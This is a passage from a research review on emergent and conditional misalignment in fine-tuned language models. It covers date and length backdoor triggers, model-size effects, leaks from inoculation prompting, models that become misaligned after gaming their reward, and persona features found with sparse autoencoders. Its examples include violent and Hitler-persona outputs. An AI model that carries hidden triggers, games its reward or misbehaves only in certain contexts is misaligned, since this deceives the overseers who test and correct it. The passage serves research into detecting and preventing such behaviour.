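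Two Gemma 3 models give some indirect support to the idea that larger models learn date boundaries more precisely. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the 27B model's average score fell from 1.11 in its best period to 0.13 after its last boundary, while the 4B model's fell only from 0.36 to 0.14. The larger model also declined to answer 46.1% of questions about later events, compared with 12.6% for the smaller one. The two smaller open models tested by Qian and colleagues, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, had even less of a boundary. Their accuracy stayed near chance throughout, yet they claimed to know roughly 70% of the values.

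These tests required models to recall details that the question left out. A future-event trigger would describe the event itself, and recognizing a familiar event is easier than recalling one, so the small models might do better with a trigger than their scores suggest. Despite its size, the larger Gemma model did not have a single sharp boundary. It had a long period of partial knowledge, from February 2023 to May 2024, in which its average score was 0.88.

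A comparison of model sizes would have to measure each model's boundary between past and future separately. The last drop in scores came in May 2024 for the 27B Gemma model and in January 2024 for the 4B one, so an event from March 2024 could be in the past for the larger model and in the future for the smaller. The test should also exclude explicit dates and balance the topics of past and future events. Otherwise a model could learn to respond to a year or a newly prominent name without judging what it knows.

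Contrast examples near the boundary might help. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was prompt length, and the backdoor also fired at lengths close to the intended one. Training on more benign examples near the boundary reduced these false activations, but it could also lower the success rate at lengths that had previously worked reliably. For a date trigger, the corresponding examples would be events from the last months before the cutoff, which are the hardest for a model to tell apart from future events.

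## How broad misalignment after narrow training varies with model size

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use no trigger. The training data contains bad examples of one kind, such as insecure code, and nothing in it marks where the bad behavior should stop. The widest comparison of model sizes so far found that larger models generalized the bad behavior more than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were more precise by default.

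Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on about 5,400 coding tasks. They trained one version of each model on answers with security flaws and another on secure answers. For almost all the open models, they did this twice, with different random seeds. They gave each version 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and collected three completions of each. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. In the completion from the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure answers, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the one from the version trained on insecure answers, the speaker went after the person with a gun.

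Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Emergent misalignment is measured as the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, which excludes any damage that fine-tuning on code in general might do. The table shows this gap for each run, with statistically significant gaps in bold. The active parameter counts come from the models' developers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
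|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | **3.06** | **4.42** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | **2.29** |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | **1.02** | **1.21** |
| GPT-4o | 200B (estimate) | unknown | **2.38** | not given |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 5.1B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | **2.06** |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | **−0.37** |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 3.3B | 0.34 | **1.00** |
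| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 3.3B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 3.6B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned in both runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the average gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). The correlation rose to 0.76 when Schreiber and Goldstein compared the share of badly misaligned completions instead of the average score.

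### How far the correlation can be trusted

A few very large models account for much of the trend. Recalculating the correlation from the gaps in the table, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.75, somewhat above the published figure. It falls to 0.49 without GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models, and to 0.34 among the nine models below 200 billion parameters. Neither of these lower correlations is statistically significant, although with so few models only a strong correlation would be. The two DeepSeek models also share their pretraining, so they are not really independent.

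Counting active instead of total parameters weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. Recalculating the correlation this way for the 12 open models lowers it from 0.74 to 0.58, which is barely significant. GPT-4o can't be included because its active parameter count is unknown. Its gap is also uncertain, because Schreiber and Goldstein use 2.38 points in the correlation but elsewhere give average scores of 90.4% and 77.0% on the same benchmark, which would make the gap only about 1.3 points.

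GPT-OSS-20B has a negative gap, which means its insecure version scored better than its secure one. The difference was not significant in either run, and leaving this model out hardly changes the correlation. Differences between models of equal size are a bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 has an average gap of 3.74, while its base version, which lacks the post-training, has a gap of 1.82. The order is reversed for the 70B Llama models, where the base model has a gap of 1.53 and the slightly newer instruct model has a gap of about zero. So post-training can apparently shift the gap in either direction by as much as a large increase in size does.

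Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, and they mostly support a size effect. The average gap for the post-trained Qwen3 models rises from 0.00 at 4B to 0.27 at 30B and 1.12 at 235B. It also rises with size between the two Llama base models and between the two GPT-OSS models, but not between the two Llama instruct models. These comparisons are small, but they are better evidence that size itself matters than the overall correlation is.

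The secure and insecure answers might also differ in ways unrelated to security. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore its alignment, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers equalized the lengths, risky advice did misalign the model again. Such a difference could change the size of every gap in the table, but it would produce a trend with model size only if larger models were more sensitive to it.

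### Smaller models and other kinds of data

Training on insecure code causes little misalignment on the usual tests in models below about 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues that found none in Qwen3-32B. They also cite Dickson and colleagues, who compared models between 1 and 32 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.63 between larger size and less misalignment (p = 0.07). The test had only about a 49% chance of detecting an effect of that strength. Since misalignment was rare at every size they tested, this result is compatible with a rise in misalignment that begins only in much larger models.

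However, 200 billion parameters is not a general threshold. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, including the 4B one. Severity still correlated with size (0.90), so size may affect how strongly the effects of bad advice spread. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports broad misalignment in OLMo 3, a 7B model, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 95% of the model's answers were aligned before this training.

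The difference between code and advice comes partly from how closely each resembles the test. Reckless medical advice is about harming people, and so are many of Schreiber and Goldstein's test sentences. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this resemblance before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they calculated how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. The same content also produced about half as much misalignment when written as code completions as when written as advice.

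This complicates comparing sizes, because a larger model may represent the training data and the test prompts as closer together or farther apart than a smaller model does. A correlation with size on one dataset could then partly reflect the particular training data and test prompts used. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues also found more misalignment from wrong advice than from insecure code, but they attribute the difference to how they generated the advice data, not to anything about code.

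The within-family evidence for advice data is contradictory. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found that medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of answers, compared with 0 to 9% for Qwen3-8B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes the same two models and finds no such difference. Its benchmark covers eight open models from 4 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets of insecure code, bad advice and other material. It measures eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

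Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 40% scores 0.25. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Qwen3-32B 0.197. Gemma 3 scored 0.217 at 4B and 0.220 at 12B, a difference within the margin of error. The highest score, 0.565, belonged to a 14B model, Ministral 3, and the 70B Llama model came second with 0.306.

Several differences in method could explain the conflict over Qwen3. The benchmark averages results across many datasets and kinds of misbehavior, while the 42% comes from medical data alone. The benchmark also used the same learning rate for every model and trained each model only once per dataset. Its scores exclude incoherent answers, and the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but only 12.9 in Qwen3-32B, so the smaller model's score is based on a more selective set of answers.

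Newer models may also differ from older ones for reasons unrelated to size. The two most recent models in the benchmark, with 31 and 27 billion parameters, had the lowest scores, 0.079 and 0.001. The 27-billion-parameter model's score may be partly an artifact, because in 48 of its 64 layers the adapters did not modify the component that combines information from different tokens. There is no reliable size trend between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and the evidence for one comes mainly from Schreiber and Goldstein's larger models.

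### Which comes first, the task or the misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model at regular points during its 40 or so training steps to see whether it learned the task before it became misaligned. The final gap doesn't show that order.

At each checkpoint they measured how much of the task the model had learned, using coding problems outside the training set. They counted the original model's code security as 0% progress and the fully trained model's as 100%. They also compared the insecure and secure versions on the alignment benchmark, and they define the safe checkpoint as the latest one at which the two did not differ significantly. The table covers the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment.

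| Model | Run | Safe checkpoint | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | step 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | step 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the safe checkpoint. They had apparently found a narrow solution first, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. Stopping early would have avoided it in five of the seven runs, with at least 90% of the task still learned. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also links misalignment to long training. Its method, which restrains chosen internal features during fine-tuning, worked well for a single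 pass through the data, but misalignment came back with further passes.

A checkpoint can pass this test and still be misaligned. In the first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a final gap of 1.34 points was not significant, so a checkpoint that passes could still have a gap of that size. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also favors late ones, because a single chance pass near the end can determine the choice. As in the earlier toy model, a general shift could also grow from the first step without being large enough to affect many answers.

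Schreiber and Goldstein looked for such a hidden shift by giving two of the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. That was closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%, so early stopping seems to have prevented most of the shift. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time under three such prompts, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the secure version. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B had probably acquired much of the general shift, even though it behaved well on ordinary prompts.

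The checkpoints also can't show whether larger models are better at finding narrow solutions. Six of the seven runs involved models with at least 70 billion parameters, because smaller models rarely became misaligned on code. Their bad behavior stayed closer to coding, but they may also have learned to write less insecure code. Each model's progress is relative to its own final level, so the percentages can't be used to compare models at equal task performance.

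### When the two can't be separated

Schreiber and Goldstein call the pattern in the table "solve-then-generalize". They contrast it with "generalize-first", in which a model picks up a general tendency, such as deceptiveness, and learns the narrow task as a result. The clearest cases involve truthfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. Training on insecure code significantly reduced truthfulness in 13 runs, nearly twice as many as became broadly misaligned. Some of these were small models, including both runs of Llama-3.1-8B. Small models can therefore generalize from insecure code to a closely related behavior without showing broader misalignment.

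In 11 of the 13 runs, truthfulness declined only after the model had learned nearly all of the task. In the other two, it declined almost immediately. The second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 5.9% of the task by its safe checkpoint for truthfulness, and the first run of Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it. With the other random seed, each of these models learned at least 93% of the task before truthfulness declined, so neither the model nor its size fixes the order of learning. The order also depends on the behavior being measured. The second DeepSeek run lost truthfulness early but showed no significant broad misalignment until after step 36.

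With medical advice, early stopping failed to prevent broad misalignment. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 in 11 of the 12 models, and the twelfth had none. By then the models had completed an average of 38.6% of the total reduction in training loss, and none had reached 90%. The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93% for code, which measures how much of the behavior the model had learned. Still, misalignment clearly appeared much sooner than with code, in small and large models alike. The last safe step was 3 for both the 4B Qwen model and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1.

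Truthfulness was easier to preserve. Seven of the 12 medical models became less truthful, four of them only after at least 90% of the loss reduction. A model could learn to give bad medical advice and still answer other factual questions truthfully, even though it was no longer harmless in general. Zhang and colleagues found that lower training loss was linked to worse alignment in most of their combinations of model and dataset, which also suggests that there was no clear narrow stage. In some runs, though, the loss dropped too quickly to show the order of events.

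### Misalignment from examples in the prompt

A model can also become broadly misaligned without fine-tuning if its prompt contains examples of bad answers. In that case, the learning rate and length of fine-tuning can't explain a difference between model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the first study of this effect found misalignment rates of 2 to 17% with medical and security examples, and no misalignment with insecure code.

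In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for broad misalignment in a wider range of models. They put eight pieces of risky advice before an unrelated question, either as examples of the assistant's answers or as documents to consult. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same advice produced broad misalignment about 30 percentage points more often when presented as examples than as documents.

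Misalignment did not increase with size across four Qwen2.5 models. With eight examples of risky financial advice, the misalignment rate was 2.7% for the 7B model and zero for the 14B, 32B and 72B models. The examples probably didn't cause the 2.7% rate, because the same advice presented as documents gave 2.0%. The 72B model stayed at zero with 64 and 128 examples. Among closed models, whose sizes are unknown, Grok 4.1 was misaligned in 10.9% of its answers after the financial examples, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers. The open models' low rates don't prove that they ignored the examples. Liu and colleagues note that long series of reckless answers often made these models refuse or become incoherent.

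## Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Most tests for broad misalignment use plain questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model can do well on these and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this conditional misalignment after each of three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction that excuses the bad behavior. The remedies kept most misbehavior out of ordinary conversations, which made it look precisely conditional, but the contexts that brought it back were often ones a developer would not expect.

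### Mixing in good examples

In the earlier experiment with poisoned fish recipes, sea-themed cues other than the fishing trip also made GPT-4o misbehave. The misalignment rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about historical guests for a seafood dinner, compared with zero for the same questions without the sea theme. Each question had about 100 answers, so the 1.4% may be a single answer. But most of the other questions showed a similar difference, and the average rate on sea-themed questions rose with the share of poisoned recipes.

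The good and bad examples can also be unrelated. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked their usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string inside a template.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned with the coding instruction | Misaligned on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
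| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

Even 5% insecure code in the training data produced some misalignment when the prompt included the coding instruction. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate hardly differed between 20% and 90% insecure code, so diluting the bad data did little to weaken the conditional behavior. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was only a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

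As in the recipe experiment, the misbehavior inside the context was broad. The coding instruction changes only the format of the answer, and the questions are still about boredom, money or gender roles, which none of the bad training examples covered. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports narrower misbehavior. Fine-tuning on good answers in one subject, such as privacy, made four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters behave worse in a related test but had little effect on tests of broad misalignment.

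Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding instruction, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. That is roughly 10 of 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. The effect is small, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and a tester who used only plain questions would probably have missed the effect.

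The same thing has happened in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) in which models became misaligned after learning to game their tasks' scoring. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of just talking. A developer could easily create this kind of conditional misalignment by accident, because safety training never covers every way people use a model.

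### A sentence about the user's situation

A sentence related to the training topic can act as a cue, even if it doesn't mention code or set a format. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice. They opened some test prompts with a sentence in which the user describes a situation related to the training topic but asks nothing about it. They attribute the results to a spurious correlation. Every bad example is about the training topic and also asks for advice on it, while general benign examples do neither. So either feature separates the bad examples from the benign ones, and the model partly relies on the topic alone, which is easier to recognize.

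To break this correlation, they copied sentences about users' situations from the training prompts into some of the benign examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the three topics.

| Training data | Plain questions | Questions after a sentence on the topic | Requests for advice on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 34.4–37.7% | 63.4–75.3% | 91.3–98.3% |
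| With 20% general benign data | 1.9–5.6% | 18.9–58.2% | 93.8–98.8% |
| With 20% benign data, half of it with copied sentences | 1.2–6.0% | 2.6–12.8% | 92.9–98.6% |

Benign data seemed almost sufficient when Kaczér and colleagues tested it with plain questions, but the second row shows how much misalignment those questions can miss. The third row shows that a 7B model can learn a much narrower condition if the data define it. The model still gave bad advice on request more than 90% of the time, but seldom when a prompt merely touched on the topic. Adding sentences copied from everyday conversations to the benign examples produced about three quarters of this improvement, while repeating the examples without an added sentence produced none. So the improvement came mainly from training the model on good answers that followed *some* description of a situation.

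### Inoculation prompting and its side effect

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behavior, then leaves the instruction out afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models.

As a side effect, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Other instructions, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," then also produced misaligned answers, although they did not in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. The highest rates of misaligned answers after training on the inoculated code were about 31%.

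An instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger the behavior. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 examples to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler when the prompt required a particular answer format. Asked for its name in this format, it said Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They set aside one in which inoculation failed, and the other nine almost never said Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. They also said it fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

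The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the training run. This is weaker evidence of a leak because the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so it may just make models more likely to play a character.

Models responded much more narrowly to a different inoculation prompt, an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. With this exact wording, they called themselves Hitler 90% of the time. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero, although some full paraphrases still brought back the name. Some prompts that did not bring back the name still increased misaligned answers to other questions, from 2% to as much as 13%. How precise a condition looks can therefore depend on which behavior the tester measures.

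The excuse can also be part of the user's request. Models trained on a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed well aligned. When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions into a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's were. The classroom prompt even stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors.

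### Training on a model's own answers

The side effect is often weaker if the model might have written the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and normal behavior otherwise. The table gives misalignment rates on unrelated questions asked with this same prompt. GPT-4.1 received a shorter version of the prompt than the other two models.

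| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% | 17.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited greatly, but Qwen3-32B hardly benefited at all. Part of the benefit in the last column may come from the format of the data, because DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was only 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but left its empty markers in place.

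A finer comparison showed an effect in both models. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. Misalignment with the prompt present rose from 0.2% for the most probable answers to 8.7% for the second least probable in DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen3-32B. This fits the earlier toy model, in which a request for bad behavior leaves less for training to change. When the answers are improbable even with the request, training has to change the model more, and the model may tie some of that change to the prompt.

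It may also help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues succeeded, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that a version of that experiment with rewritten prompts and ordinary fine-tuning did not prevent broad misalignment.

### Which similar prompts bring the behavior back

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, sorted the prompts that bring back an inoculated behavior into four kinds:

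- **Negations**, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant."
- **Prompts with the same structure**, such as "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant."
- **Prompts with the same keywords**, such as a remark that good and evil are complex concepts.
- **Prompts about the training topic**, such as a job at an adventure sports shop for a model trained on dangerous sports advice.

All four kinds caused leaks. The team chose three setups where inoculation was known to have this problem, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They also tested an alternative in which a separate adapter supplies the bad behavior during training and the developer then removes the adapter. They found no new leaks in these setups with the simplest version. This makes sense because the model never sees an instruction that could become a trigger.

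Including an invented word in a prompt doesn't guarantee that misalignment will appear only with that exact prompt either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts that contained a made-up token for a quarantine. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still led to misaligned answers, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

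Similarity between the model's activations predicts these leaks better than similarity of wording. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models against five kinds of bad advice. For each of 18 system prompts, they compared the activations just before the model began to answer with the average activations for the training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between similarity and the rate of unwanted behavior. In the second experiment, the unwanted behavior was writing in capital letters.

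| Behavior | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of wording and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The second measure comes from a separate model that compares texts. It probably did badly on capital letters because prompts like "Do not write in uppercase" resemble the inoculation prompt but mean the opposite. Some of the misalignment prompts, such as "You give bad advice", explicitly describe bad behavior, which may account for part of the correlation. Still, the result suggests that the condition has a gradual rather than sharp boundary, as does Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment declines with distance from the training prompts.

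Training on near misses can teach models to recognize a condition more exactly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a clause to the inoculation prompt saying that it applied only in the presence of a certain password. When the prompt had a wrong password or none, they paired it with clean answers. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one. In all six combinations of model and trait, even the most effective of these produced much less of the unwanted trait than the correct password did.

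### Conditions that nobody intended

Ordinary post-training can accidentally make a behavior conditional, even when none of the data is misaligned. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each with its own topics and style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn to associate a behavior with incidental features of the dataset that taught it. The paper traces several examples in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

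Another example involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's math datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX and 65% of the answers use a Python algebra package. In its other math data, 0.07% of the prompts contain LaTeX. Tülu 3 cannot run the package and sometimes invents its output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to math problems without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

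They also tested whether the data caused such a condition. About 250 training examples ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples or adding some with true claims reduced the problem, and every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. As with the copied sentences, contrast examples narrowed the condition without making the behavior much less reliable where it was appropriate.

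### Whether larger models confine misalignment better

None of these researchers set out to measure how model size affects conditional misalignment, and their results don't show a clear trend. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the differences between them can't be used to judge the effect of size. However, a model can respond more strongly to a cue without misbehaving less when the cue is absent. GPT-4.1 had higher rates of misalignment than GPT-4o with the coding instruction, but after training on poisoned recipes it also misbehaved more on questions that had nothing to do with the sea.

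DeepSeek-V3.1 has far more total parameters than Qwen3-32B, though only slightly more active ones. The two models were about equally misaligned after training on another model's answers to the trivia data. Training each model on its own answers instead reduced misalignment far more in DeepSeek-V3.1. But the models come from different developers and found different answers probable, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

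Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison within a model family in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on three harmful datasets with inoculation prompts, and tested each model with and without those prompts. Further training to answer the same way in both cases brought misalignment with the prompt close to zero in all three models. Their main results average over the models, which hides any difference between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. Each test had only 40 answers, and a model with no misaligned answers could still have a true rate of about 7%, so the tests could easily miss a moderate difference in leakage between the two sizes.

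Kwon and colleagues used the same data and prompts for two sizes of Qwen2.5, but they compare the sizes mainly by correlation, which measures how well similarity predicts misbehavior, not how much of it leaks. For the 7B model, they report 1.2% misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. A more useful comparison would include the same two rates for the 14B model and the rates for the harmless prompts at both sizes.

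In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, the misbehavior stayed mostly within the training subject in both the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. It spread to another subject most clearly in Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, where training on safety data raised misalignment on privacy questions to 13%, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy data. This is slight evidence that misbehavior spreads less to other subjects in larger models, but it covers a narrow range of sizes and one pair of subjects.

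Schreiber and Goldstein cite a difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B from Chua and colleagues' *Thought Crime* (2025), which covers backdoors and emergent misalignment in reasoning models, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. That difference is in general misalignment, without a trigger, so it doesn't show whether the larger model would limit the misbehavior to a particular context.

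Accidental conditions show no consistent pattern with model size either. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that make models misapply common behaviors, and reported the share of the 75 resulting prompts that succeeded. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, but Haiku is its smallest line and Opus its largest. In the 4.5 generation, the share of prompts that made the model wrongly contradict the user was 52% for Haiku, 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus. For unnecessary code, the shares were 28%, 15% and 32%, and for ignoring a user's distress or other needs, they were 12%, 91% and 39%. These figures measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users would encounter them, and the three models probably differ in training as well as size.

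## Whether triggered and general misalignment use the same internal features

A model that misbehaves only after a trigger can give the same bad answer as one that misbehaves on almost any question, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the same internal process produced it in both models. One hypothesis is that the trigger increases the activation of the persona features that drive general misalignment, and these features produce the bad answers. The other is that the trigger causes bad answers through a separate pathway that doesn't involve a persona.

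If triggered and general misalignment share the same persona features, other inputs that activate those features, such as a request to play a villain, might also set off the misbehavior. How precisely the misbehavior is limited to its trigger would then depend on how the model connects the trigger to those features. If triggered misalignment uses a separate pathway, the backdoor could still work after a developer suppresses the persona features.

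For a model that misbehaves only with its trigger, the hypotheses predict:

| Test | Shared persona features | Separate pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the features on a plain prompt | Normal level | Normal level |
| Measure them just before the answer to a triggered prompt | Raised | Normal level |
| Remove them with the trigger present | Misbehavior falls | Little change |
| Remove them without the trigger | No change | No change |
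| Add them without the trigger | Misbehavior appears | Misbehavior appears |

Only the second and third tests can distinguish the hypotheses. Adding persona features causes misbehavior even in models that never learned a trigger, so we can't use it to learn how a trigger works. Both hypotheses could also be partly right, if the model processes the trigger separately through most of its layers and then uses the same features as general misalignment near the end.

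### Finding persona features

To separate the overlapping features in a model's activations, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each h is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the h values at zero, so a few features account for each activation and researchers can try to interpret them one by one.

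Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning on bad data increased their average activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and selected 1,000 candidates. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehavior, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning the model a persona.

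The persona feature rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when the prompt included a coding instruction. The shared hypothesis could explain both results if training raises the persona feature slightly on every prompt and a cue from the training data raises it enough to affect the answer. This is only a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not measure the feature with and without such a cue.

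The steering results extend beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35%. Weakening one feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 9B reduced its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. In the three models where the team tested features picked at random from those that had shifted most, these almost never caused coherent misalignment. However, the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best to weaken, so a misaligned model probably relies on several.

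### Removing and adding a persona subspace

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona before any bad training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the described speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The resulting subspaces overlapped across subject areas about 657 times as much as random ones would.

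Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added it to the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
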